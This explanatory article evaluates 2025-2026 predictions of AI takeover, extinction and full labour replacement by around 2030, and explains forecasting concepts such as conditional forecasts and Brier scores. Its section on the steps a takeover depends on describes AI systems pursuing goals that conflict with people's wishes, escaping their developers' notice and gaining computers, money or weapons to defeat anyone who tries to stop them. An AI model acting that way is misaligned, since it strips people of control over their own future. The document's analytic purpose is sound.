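# Predictions of AI takeover, human extinction or full labour replacement by 2028 to 2030, and how to evaluate them

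## The claims and the terms needed to judge them

Since 2025, several AI researchers, executives and investors have predicted that artificial intelligence will take control from people, kill everyone, or do nearly all human work by about 2030. They include staff of the companies that build the most capable AI systems, a member of OpenAI's board, and the chief executive of Anthropic. Their predictions all assume that AI will soon equal or surpass people at most mental work. Judging the predictions of takeover or extinction also requires evidence about what AI systems would try to do and whether anyone could stop them, while judging the predictions of full labour replacement requires evidence about what employers, customers and governments would choose.

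*Takeover* means that AI systems gain lasting control over important decisions against people's will. *Extinction* means that every human dies. It is narrower than takeover, since AI systems could keep control permanently while people live on. *Full labour replacement* means that machines do nearly all paid work, mental and physical, and employers no longer hire people for it. Machines being able to do the work is a weaker condition, because software that can prepare a tax return doesn't replace accountants until clients choose it and the law allows it. Full labour replacement could happen while governments remain in charge, and a takeover could happen while most people still have jobs.

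The table lists the best-known claims. Where a speaker gave a length of time instead of a date, the deadline is counted from the day of the statement.

| Speaker and date | Event | Deadline | Probability | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nikola Jurkovic, 26 November 2026 | Humanity destroyed or disempowered | End of 2030 | About 50% | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Jacob Coxon, 9 September 2026 | AI kills everyone | "End of the decade" | None ("could") | None |
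| Evan Hubinger, 9 September 2026 | AI kills all humans | September 2036 | Above 10% | None |
| Paul Christiano, 9 November 2026 | Takeover | November 2029 | About 50% | Development as fast as possible |
| Paul Christiano, 16 November 2026 | Takeover | November 2027 | About 10% | None |
| Paul Christiano, 16 November 2026 | Superintelligence exists | November 2027 | About one in three | No slowdown |
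| Roman Yampolskiy, September 2025 | 99% unemployment | 2030 | None (stated flatly) | None |
| Dario Amodei, 28 May 2025 | Half of entry-level white-collar jobs gone, unemployment at 10–20% | May 2026 to May 2030 | None ("could") | None |
| Vinod Khosla, March 2026 | AI able to do 80% of jobs | From about 2030 | None (stated flatly) | None |
| Citrini Research, 22 February 2026 | US unemployment at 10.2%, share prices down 38% | June 2028 | None (a scenario) | None |

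### Extinction and takeover

Jurkovic works at METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems for serious risks. On Thanksgiving 2026 he posted an open letter to his family on X. Faisal (2026), in *AI Researcher Warns Humanity Faces a 'Coin Toss' on Survival by 2030*, quoted its central sentence, which said that without a "substantial deliberate slowdown" at the frontier of AI, the chance that humanity is "destroyed or disempowered before the end of 2030" resembles a coin toss. Retellings can easily drop this condition, as the headline of Deccan Chronicle's *AI Poses 50% Risk to Humanity by 2030, Researcher Warns* (2026) does. The word "disempowered" is equally important, because a 50% chance of either outcome is compatible with almost any chance of extinction between zero and 50%.

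Jurkovic also estimated a 5 to 20% chance that people will be unable to celebrate the holidays at the end of 2027. This outcome is even broader, because it includes severe disruption of everyday life as well as takeover, so a bad enough pandemic or cyberattack would also count. According to Faisal, Jurkovic presented all these numbers as personal assessments and has acknowledged that he sees higher risks than many of his peers.

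The September claims came from two posts less than an hour and a half apart, which Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduced. Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems pursue what people intend), replied that Coxon was correct and put his own estimate at ">10% within the next decade". The end of the decade is 2029 or 2030, depending on how one counts, while Hubinger's ten years run to September 2036. Twelve days later, The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) combined Hubinger's percentage with the year 2030, which neither post had done.

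Other insiders were vaguer. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI replied to Hubinger that he did not know his probabilities for literal extinction, though he called the pace of development frightening. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, told the BBC in an interview that 10% was "a not unreasonable estimate" of the chance that AI wipes out humanity. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reported the remark without a deadline, while Faisal gave Hinton's timeframe as a decade.

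Christiano has made the most detailed of these forecasts. He heads the Alignment Research Center, once led alignment work at OpenAI, and joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026. Semafor described him as a longstanding believer that AI would advance fairly gradually and that people would make it safe, so his November numbers mark a change. At the start of his first Hinton Lecture in Toronto, he announced "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). He defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursuing their own goals would "call the shots", as humans do today, and anyone who wanted to stop them, even a president, would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

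That definition depends on whether people could reverse the situation, so it would cover a case in which they willingly handed over power and later could not take it back. It does not specify how many people would die. Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during a takeover or soon after. When pressed on what he meant by "high", he said takeover within three years was "something like a coin flip" if development goes as fast as it can. He hoped governments would slow development, but still considered the risk exceptionally high if they did.

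The most widely repeated sentence from the lecture was Christiano's remark that, for most people in the room, an AI accident was the most likely cause of death. *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) led with it. Wells made a stronger claim than Christiano's in a subheading, that AI will *probably* kill most of us. The most likely of many causes can still account for a minority of deaths. If AI caused 30% of the audience's deaths and every other cause accounted for a smaller share, Christiano's remark would be true even though 70% of the audience would die of something else.

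A week later he gave figures for a single year, speaking as a private citizen and not for OpenAI. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview published by Patel (2026), he said of takeover that "we are looking more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) turned this into a point estimate, but his wording was less precise. If Christiano meant only that the risk is closer to 10% than to 1% in order of magnitude, anything above roughly 3% would fit, because 3% is about three times 1% and a third of 10%. His figure also takes into account that companies may slow down. He said the risk is significantly more than 10% if they press ahead without precautions that would delay them much.

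The one-in-three figure in the same interview is for superintelligence arriving within a year if nobody slows down. He used "superintelligence" to mean AI that is much better than humans at almost everything, and that people would have very little chance of controlling or competing with. The arrival of such AI would not itself be a takeover, so adding the two figures or quoting one as the other would misstate both.

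### Work

On the podcast *The Diary of a CEO*, Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, made the most extreme claim about jobs. *AI expert says it's 'not a question' that AI will take over* (Burleigh, 2025) reports that he forecast 99% unemployment in the next five years and said even 10% would be "scary". The 99% is the unemployment rate he predicts, not his confidence in the prediction. He allowed one exception, work that customers prefer a human to do, and added that anything else "can be fully automated". That is a separate claim from the unemployment forecast, because machines could be able to do a job for years before workers lose it. Of the claims in the table, only his unemployment forecast amounts to full labour replacement by 2030.

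Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted much less than full labour replacement. In an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), he said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20% within one to five years. The first of those years ended in May 2026. Unemployment of 20% would approach the worst of the Great Depression, but four out of five people in the labour force would still be working.

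Amodei's account has also changed since then, as Lichtenberg (2026) traced in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar*. In January 2026 Amodei called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". In May he argued that when AI does 90% of a job, people move into the remaining 10% and become perhaps ten times as productive. In June he suggested that lasting job loss might be intrinsic to the technology. Anyone who cites "Amodei's prediction" therefore needs to give its date. Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote in July that he saw no significant effect on the US labour market so far.

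Lichtenberg (2026), in *OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla believes AI will be able to do 80%*, quoted the forecast by Khosla, a venture capitalist and early investor in OpenAI, that from about 2030 AI will have the ability to do "80% of all jobs, so two-thirds of all jobs". The two fractions differ, and Khosla's period begins in 2030, though the headline presented that year as a deadline. The forecast is about ability, but Khosla also expects job losses to follow. He said that most of the $15 trillion of American output that he counts as labour will go away, and he described the years from 2030 to 2040 as the chaotic ones, which puts much of that loss after 2030.

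The last claim came from investment writers. Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), which grew out of a question from the investor Alap Shah, is written as a memo dated 30 June 2028. In the memo, US unemployment has just reached 10.2%, and the S&P 500 share index is 38% below its October 2026 peak. The crisis feeds itself. As AI improves, companies lay off office workers and spend part of the savings on more AI. Those workers then spend less, sales fall, and companies protect their margins by cutting more staff and buying more AI. A recession normally slows investment in whatever caused it, but in this scenario spending on AI replaces wages, so it can grow while companies' total costs shrink.

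The preface calls this "a scenario, not a prediction". Invezz's *Citrini research* (2026) nevertheless stated in its headline that the S&P 500 was "to drop 38%" by June 2028. Lichtenberg reported that the essay had more than 85 million views on X and that the Dow Jones share index fell more than 800 points on the Monday after the essay circulated.

### How the claims differ in kind

Yampolskiy stated his claim as a certainty, so a single failure would refute it. If most adults who want a job still have one at the end of 2030, he will have been wrong, even if that changes by 2035.

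Jurkovic, Hubinger and Christiano gave probabilities, which are harder to prove wrong. Jurkovic gave a 50% chance that people would still be in charge at the end of 2030 if companies never slowed down, and his forecast doesn't apply if they do. People still being in charge then would therefore not prove him wrong. Someone who is unsure should give a probability, but a single outcome is only weak evidence of whether that probability was a good one.

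A speaker who says something "could" happen commits to less than one who gives a probability. Amodei's sentence about entry-level jobs is compatible with both mass unemployment and full employment in 2030, so testing it requires first asking how likely he thinks the outcome is. Coxon's sentence reports what other people believe, so a survey of AI company staff could confirm it, even if those staff were wrong about AI.

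A scenario describes one path in detail, and each added detail makes the whole path less likely. There is almost no chance that unemployment and share prices will both match Citrini's exact figures in June 2028, but the essay is still useful for showing how one event might lead to another. A reader can judge whether its feedback loop is realistic without relying on the exact figures. *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario about humans losing control of AI, should be read the same way.

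Khosla's claim about ability could come true without anyone losing a job. The title of Patel's interview, about AIs that "can overthrow the government" possibly being a year away, is also about ability. Evidence that AIs have these abilities is not evidence that they will replace workers or overthrow a government.

### Forecasting terms

A *probability forecast* assigns a number between 0 and 100% to an event with a deadline. One way to interpret the number is as the price of a bet. Someone who sincerely puts takeover at 10% should consider $10 a fair price for a bet that pays $100 if takeover happens by the deadline, ignoring the difficulty of collecting the money afterward.

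Comparing forecasts with different deadlines requires converting them to a common period. If the risk is the same every year, at *h*, the chance of the event within *t* years is 1 − (1 − *h*)^*t*. On that assumption, a 10% chance over ten years, the bottom of Hubinger's range, is about 1% a year, or about 4% by the end of 2030. Jurkovic's 50% chance is about 16% a year, and Christiano's 50% chance over three years is about 21% a year. Some of the gap arises because Hubinger's forecast covers only extinction, while the other two are conditional and cover broader events. The yearly risk is also unlikely to be constant, and Christiano said that much of it lies beyond the first year.

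A *conditional forecast* applies only if a stated condition is met. To turn one into an overall probability, you also need the chance that the condition is met and the risk if it is not. Jurkovic, for example, gives a 50% risk if there is no slowdown. If we assume, for illustration, a 30% chance of a slowdown and a 10% risk if one happens, the overall risk is 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 10%, or 38%. Two people can accept Jurkovic's number and still disagree widely about the overall risk by 2030 if only one of them expects governments to bring about a slowdown.

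A *base rate* is how often events of a given kind have happened in the past. Suppose a city promises to open a new rail line in March, and 4 of the last 20 lines opened on the promised date. The base rate is 20%, which is a sensible first estimate of the chance that this line will open on time, before considering its budget or engineers.

The set of past cases behind that figure is the *reference class*, and the choice of class can decide the answer. If the new line runs in a tunnel, perhaps only the 8 earlier tunnels should count, of which 1 (12.5%) opened on time. If the contractor has built 5 lines and finished 3 as promised, the figure is 60%. Each of the three percentages is correct for its own class. Choosing a class is harder still for AI, because several kinds of past event resemble a takeover, but only loosely. Every past announcement that the world was about to end has been wrong,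 while past encounters between societies with very unequal technology often ended badly for the weaker side. The record of failed announcements is also somewhat unreliable as evidence, because an extinction leaves nobody to record it. Any people who look back over their history will find that they have survived so far, however dangerous that history was.

*Calibration* is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 70% chance, about seventy of them happen. Measuring calibration takes many forecasts, so nobody can check it for a person who has made only one prediction about 2030. A well-calibrated forecaster can also be unhelpful. In a town where it rains on three days out of ten, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone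 decide which days to carry an umbrella.

The *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging weather forecasts, rewards both calibration and informativeness. It is the average of (*p* − *o*)² over all forecasts, where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. An 80% forecast of rain scores 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it stays dry. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

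Because the Brier score squares the error, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. If an event's true chance is *p* and a forecaster announces *q*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², where lower is better. This is lowest when *q* equals *p*, and any other answer adds (*q* − *p*)² on average. For rare disasters that penalty is small. Giving a 10% risk a probability of zero adds only 0.01, although the difference matters a great deal to anyone deciding what to do. Extinction forecasts are even harder to judge, because they can be scored only if extinction doesn't happen, so a forecaster who gives it 5% will always score better than one who gives it 50%. Scores can therefore separate good forecasters of AI from bad ones only on other questions, such as what AI systems will be able to do by a certain date.

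Forecasts of *when* something will happen have one more trap, the difference between the most likely year and the median year. The median is the year by whose end the event has reached a 50% chance of having happened. Consider an invented forecast for the arrival of some future AI system, in which no year after 2031 gets more than 5%:

| Year | Chance that it arrives in that year | Chance that it has arrived by the end of that year |
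|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 18% | 28% |
| 2029 | 12% | 40% |
| 2030 | 8% | 48% |
| 2031 | 5% | 53% |
| Later or never | 47% | |

The most likely single year is 2028 and the median year is 2031. A journalist who asks this forecaster for the most likely date will hear "2028", even though the forecaster thinks there is a 72% chance that the system will not exist by the end of that year. The most likely year falls before the median whenever the probabilities rise quickly to a peak and then decline over many years. Forecasts of AI often have that shape, because a forecaster who expects fast progress must still allow for unforeseen obstacles, which can add decades, while good luck can save only a year or two.

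## Stating a claim so that it can be checked

Two people who disagree about whether AI will take over by 2030 should be able to agree now on what would show, when the date comes, which of them was right. To do that they need to settle six things:

1. The event. "Destroyed or disempowered" covers two outcomes, and each needs its own forecast.
2. The threshold, meaning how much has to happen. "Mass unemployment" could mean 10% or 99%.
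3. The deadline, as a calendar date. "The end of the decade" could mean 2029 or 2030.
4. The probability, as a number or a range. "Could" is compatible with almost any number.
5. The condition, if there is one, and how to tell whether it still holds.
6. The source that will settle the matter, such as an official statistic, a test or a panel of judges whom both sides accept.

The threshold is often the hardest part to define, because many AI forecasts concern abilities that nobody can measure directly. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, forecasts the arrival of an *Automated Coder*, an AI for which the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. To estimate a date, the group used METR's *time horizon*, which measures the coding tasks an AI can complete by how long they would take a person. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead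 (2026) conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they did not know what time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one would. AI could therefore progress from day-long tasks to year-long ones while people still disagreed about whether an Automated Coder existed. The group now prefers to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies, which is closer to the definition.

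A predicted date also needs a probability. The title of *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gives only a year. In November 2025 they added a note "to prevent misunderstandings", explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year for human-level AI when they published and that their medians were later.

When a prediction's deadline is years away, interim predictions let people start checking it early. *AI 2027* contained many of these, so less than a year after its publication, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) could compare the scenario with events. It found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and a preliminary update in July 2026 raised this to about 75%.

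### Several dates in one prediction

"AI takeover by 2030" could refer to any of several moments, possibly years apart. In the AI newsletter issue *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) listed six things people may mean when they say how much time is left, from the development of an AI with particular abilities to the death of every human. The table adapts that list and adds a similar one for labour replacement.

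| What happens | How people would find out |
|---|---|
| **Takeover and extinction** | |
| An AI has the necessary abilities | Tests, which at first only its developer may be able to run |
| The developer or its customers put it to use | Product releases and company disclosures |
| People lose the power to change course | Possibly not until later |
| The loss of control becomes visible | Attempts to stop the AI fail |
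| People die | Death counts |
| **Work** | |
| AI can do the tasks in a job | Tests on realistic work |
| Employers use AI for those tasks | Surveys and usage data |
| Jobs disappear | Employers' payroll records |
| Measured unemployment rises | Household surveys |

Mowshowitz's estimates for 2027 depended on which event he was predicting. He put the chance of an AI that can take over AI research at somewhat under 50%, but thought it unlikely, though realistic, that humanity would pass the point of no return that year. He defined this as the point after which human decisions can no longer, in practice, change the outcome. People might identify it only in hindsight, when they try to shut a system down and fail. A bet on takeover by the end of 2030 should therefore allow for late discovery, for example by having judges decide at the end of 2031 whether people had already lost control a year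 earlier.

The gap between ability and effect also explains some disagreements that look like disagreements about AI progress. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that many people who worry little about AI catastrophe expect artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most mental work) very soon, but expect it to take a long time to transform the world. She suggests asking them how fast physical technology would advance if, in 2028, AI could do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers who develop batteries, materials, robots and spacecraft. The answer is the number of years of progress, at the old pace, that those fields would make in each calendar year. Two people who both predict AGI by 2028 may answer "two" and "fifty", and so expect very different things of 2030.

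### The steps each claim depends on

For AI to take over by 2030, several things have to happen before the deadline:

- AI speeds up AI research enough to raise the pace of progress.
- AI becomes at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental work.
- Some of these AI systems pursue goals that conflict with what people want.
- Their developers fail to notice, or notice and keep running them.
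- The systems gain enough access to computers, money, weapons or human helpers to defeat anyone who tries to stop them.
- They keep control permanently.
- For extinction, every human also dies, whether the systems intend it or not.

The first step is not necessary, since AI could reach expert level through ordinary progress, but most predictions for the next few years rely on that step.

Full labour replacement by 2030 depends on a different chain:

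- AI can do nearly all the mental work that people now do for pay.
- Robots can do nearly all the physical work.
- The machines cost less than workers, and manufacturers can build enough of them.
- The law allows employers to use them, and customers accept the result.
- Employers use them to cut staff, and not just to produce more with the staff they have.
- People who lose their jobs find no other paid work, including kinds of work that do not exist yet.

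In both chains, a slow step can make the prediction wrong even if every step happens eventually. A critic should be able to name the step they expect to fail or take too long, and a supporter should have evidence for later steps as well as the early ones.

### A worked example: powerful AI by early 2027

In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Ryan Greenblatt carefully tried to make that prediction testable in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, which he wrote in about November 2025 for Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit.

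Anthropic had described powerful AI as equal to or better than Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Amodei had added that it could work alone on tasks for days or weeks, and that its developer could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. No test can establish that a machine is "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner", so Greenblatt asked what work such a system could take over. He named three kinds:

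- all or virtually all AI research and development, at a pace at least comparable to what human researchers achieve
- all or virtually all the scientific research that people can do remotely, at any one company or laboratory, in most relevant fields
- the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely, although there might not be enough computing power to do them all at once

Greenblatt read "early 2027" as the first third of the year but allowed until the end of June. If AI obviously can't do any of the three at the start of July 2027, Anthropic's prediction has clearly failed. The result is open to some argument if AI can do only one of the three, though Greenblatt treated the automation of AI research as the minimum that Anthropic had predicted.

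The probability was harder to determine because Anthropic's wording varied. In a blog post, the company wrote "we expect". In its formal submission to the White House, it made the weaker claim that powerful AI could emerge "as soon as late 2026 or 2027". In the essay that the blog post cited, Amodei was weaker still, allowing that powerful AI could take much longer. Greenblatt assumed that Anthropic meant about 50%, and therefore thought that one miss should not count too heavily against the company. His own estimate, made before 2026, was about 6%.

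Greenblatt thought that employees of AI companies could judge fairly easily whether AI had taken over AI research. The other two kinds of work would take longer to judge, because an AI needs time to learn the specifics of each job. Outsiders might have to wait even longer if a company did not release its best model.

He also wanted a way to check the prediction before mid-2027. Anthropic had published almost nothing about what it expected along the way, apart from Amodei's forecasts of how much code AI would write. Greenblatt considered this a poor measure, since Anthropic's employees reported that AI sped them up by only 20 to 40% at a time when it probably already wrote most of the code they added to the company's systems. He therefore worked backward from powerful AI in March 2027, using the sequence of events in *AI 2027*. The scenario reaches a comparable level in September 2027, and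 he judged that AI in October 2025 was where the scenario had placed it in June. Events that take 27 months in the scenario would have to fit into the 17 months from October 2025 to March 2027, or about 60% of the time. That gave these milestones:

| Date | What should be true if powerful AI arrives in March 2027 |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | AI makes research engineers 1.3 times as fast |
| March 2026 | 1.8 times as fast; AI completes most tasks that take an engineer a day |
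| June 2026 | Almost 3 times as fast; most tasks that take two weeks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times as fast; most tasks that take many months |
| December 2026 | AI does all or virtually all research engineering |
| February 2027 | AI does all or virtually all AI research and development |
| March 2027 | Powerful AI |

Greenblatt inferred the milestones, and Anthropic never endorsed them. They also assume fairly smooth progress, so a sudden breakthrough in early 2027 could make the prediction come true even if every earlier milestone had been missed. They are useful because they would clearly distinguish the prediction from Greenblatt's own view by the summer. He expected progress to be three or four times slower, with December 2026 looking like the table's entry for March 2026.

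He then wrote down how he would change his mind. If AI met the June 2026 milestone on time, he would raise his probability of powerful AI by early 2027 from 6% to perhaps 15% and expect AI to be speeding up engineering more than tenfold by the end of the year. If 2026 went as he expected, he would move his forecasts slightly later, and he thought Anthropic should then admit its mistake. Forecasters who commit to such changes in advance find it harder to explain away a surprise.

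### A second example: "99% unemployment by 2030"

Yampolskiy's prediction already contains a number and a date, and official unemployment statistics appear every month. But the official unemployment rate could be a very poor test if what he predicts happens.

In the United States, the Bureau of Labor Statistics generally counts people as unemployed only if they have no job, are available for work and have looked for work in the past four weeks. The *labour force* consists of the employed and the unemployed together, and the unemployment rate is the unemployed as a share of the labour force. People who stop looking drop out of both numbers. Imagine a country of 100 adults in which half the jobs disappear and everyone who loses one gives up the search:

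| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Employed | 60 | 30 |
| Looking for work | 3 | 3 |
| Neither | 37 | 67 |
| Unemployment rate | 4.8% | 9.1% |
| Employed share of adults | 60% | 30% |

The unemployment rate after this collapse is lower than the US rate in some ordinary recessions. If the last three people also stopped looking for work, the rate would be zero. People might well stop looking if machines did nearly everything and governments paid everyone an income, so the official unemployment rate could be low even under full labour replacement.

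The same effect occurred on a small scale in November 2026. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that the number of jobs fell by 6,000, but the unemployment rate also fell because the labour force shrank by about 178,000. This is not evidence that AI is replacing workers, since retirement and lower immigration can also shrink a labour force.

The employed share of the population avoids this problem, because it falls when someone loses a job, whether or not they look for another. Ageing and longer education also lower it, so it is better to count only people aged 25 to 54. Yampolskiy's prediction could then read: "In December 2030, fewer than 1% of US residents aged 25 to 54 will have a paid job, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' household survey. Probability: at least 95%." He named no country, and the 95% is a lenient reading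 of a prediction he stated without hedging. The 1% would have to include the jobs he exempted because customers prefer a human to do them.

This version is easy to check, but the prediction would count as failed if 5% of people still had jobs, even though that world would look much like the one he described. Asking a forecaster for the chance that the share of people with jobs falls below 70%, 50%, 20% and 1% would be more informative. Under the official definition, a single hour of paid work in a week also counts as employment. Total hours worked would be a useful second measure in case people keep their jobs in name while machines do nearly all the work.

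Greenblatt's method of working backward applies here too. The employed share of Americans aged 25 to 54 has been around 80% in recent years. To reach 1% by December 2030, falling at a steady rate from December 2026, it would have to drop by about two-thirds every year, to roughly 27% at the end of 2027, 9% at the end of 2028 and 3% at the end of 2029. If the fall started later, it would have to be steeper.

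### When a condition makes a forecast impossible to refute

Jurkovic's 50% applies only if there is no "substantial deliberate slowdown" of frontier AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) attaches nearly the same condition to its forecast that a *Superhuman AI Researcher* will probably arrive in 2027. A company with such an AI would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Such conditions are reasonable, because the speed of AI development depends partly on decisions that nobody can predict well. But over four years some company will almost certainly postpone something for the sake of safety, and if nobody has defined "substantial", a forecaster whose predicted disaster doesn't happen can always point to that delay. Similarly, an optimist who predicts that AI will be safe "if developers are careful"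 can respond to any catastrophe by saying that the developers were careless.

What counts as a slowdown became a practical question on 30 November 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive rejected a pause in AI development but argued for slowing down enough to "navigate it safely". He also said that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast amount of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage, in which Amodei said the company mainly wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports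 that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary.

Jurkovic had posted his letter four days earlier. If any deliberate delay at a leading company counts as a slowdown, his condition was already unmet when he wrote the letter.

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That is a sensible way to measure how much the delay might set Anthropic back, but someone forecasting takeover needs to know how much later dangerous AI will arrive. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reported that the median estimate from the AI Futures Project's model is two to three days. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research and its competitors' work continue during the delay. Three days is about 0.2% of the time left until the end of 2030.

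The model may be wrong. Lifland thinks it slightly understates this delay, and in November the group admitted that it was surprised by METR's latest estimates of how much AI was speeding up progress. Even if the true delay were ten times as long, dangerous AI would arrive only about a month later, so the "no slowdown" condition still held in early December 2026 for forecasts that run to 2030. Anthropic's own prediction of powerful AI had no such condition, and a delay of a few days would do little to excuse the company if it misses the July 2027 deadline.

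Other measures could add up to more. Amodei also promised, as an experiment, that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making AI more capable. He proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The table gives the estimated effects of both waits if companies kept them up while AI increasingly automated AI research. *Top-Expert-Dominating AI* means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks.

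| Waiting period | Delay to Superhuman AI Researcher | Delay to Top-Expert-Dominating AI |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. They explain that researchers would carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compared the 14-day promise to slowing a car from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon.

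Whether a two-month delay is substantial depends on the deadline. It could easily determine whether a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives by the end of 2027, but it would matter much less to a forecast for 2030. The condition should therefore specify how long a delay must be to count as substantial, and whether several short delays are added together.

Someone also has to check that a delay was real. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and moved its computing power to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Outsiders can't easily tell, but the independent evaluators who have begun working inside Anthropic might be able to if they have access to its training plans.

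One workable version of Jurkovic's condition is "Before the end of 2030, no law, agreement or company decision stops the leading developers from training new frontier models, or from using them for AI research, for more than six months in total." Judges could apply this rule without estimating when AI would otherwise have arrived. The rule would not cover a limit on computing power that greatly slowed research without stopping it, so the two sides might want to add a separate threshold for that.

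A forecast of the risk if nobody slows AI development can mislead even when "slows" is precisely defined, because slowdowns don't happen at random. Governments are more likely to impose one after an alarming accident. If there is no slowdown by 2030, one reason may be that AI turned out to be less dangerous than people feared. The risk in futures where nobody slows down could therefore be lower than the risk under a policy of never slowing down, whatever the warning signs. Forecasters should say which risk they are estimating.

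A conditional forecast can't be refuted if its condition isn't met. The simplest fix is to add a second forecast for that case. Jurkovic's forecast of takeover or extinction by 2030 assumes no substantial slowdown. If he also gave the risk with a substantial slowdown, one of his two forecasts would apply whatever companies and governments did. Christiano's estimate of roughly 10% for the year to November 2027 doesn't need a second number, because it already allows for the chance that companies slow down.

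## How often confident technology predictions have come true

Once a prediction names a definite event and a deadline, you can compare it with earlier predictions of the same kind. Researchers have scored several collections of technology forecasts and found hit rates from 14% to 76%. Much of that spread comes from differences in what the studies counted as a hit.

### Forecasts of technology in general

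In their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they considered "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century". For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight technical experts grade the list on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What?". About 45% of the innovations received an average grade of at least "Okay", meaning a good prediction that had come true. Business use of computers and satellite broadcasts to homes did best, while human hibernation and nuclear explosives for mining were among the worst. About 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were correct, compared with fewer than half in other fields. Albright's explanation was that computing had been getting steadily cheaper and more capable, a trend already visible in 1967.

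A hit rate of 45% is bad only if the forecasters expected to do better. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, worked out what Kahn and Wiener probably expected from their second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations. They called these even-money bets "give or take a factor of five", meaning odds between 1:5 and 5:1, or probabilities between 17% and 83%. They must therefore have given each of the first 100 more than 83%. If they gave each one 90%, their Brier score would be 0.45 × 0.1² + 0.55 × 0.9², or 0.45, which is worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%.

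*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) scored about 300 forecasts from many sources on both the event and its date. A forecast was a hit if the event came early or late by no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted date. For a prediction made in December 2026 about December 2030, the rule allows about 14 months either way, from October 2029 to February 2032. An event in 2028 would therefore be a miss and one in 2031 a hit, the reverse of how a strict deadline of December 2030 would score them.

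They also found that events came earlier than predicted about as often as they came later, so the record doesn't support the idea that forecasters are generally too optimistic about dates. Expert judgment was best at predicting whether something would happen, while extrapolation from data was best at predicting when. An AI researcher's belief that superhuman AI is coming may therefore deserve more trust than their estimate of when it will arrive.

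A 2012 follow-up by the same research group checked a larger sample of 1,055 forecasts and again found that short-range ones were more accurate, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) applied the 30% rule to 435 forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead and found that 35% were hits. Extrapolations from data succeeded 48% of the time and expert opinions 16%, though nearly all the expert opinions came from one 1964 study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute.

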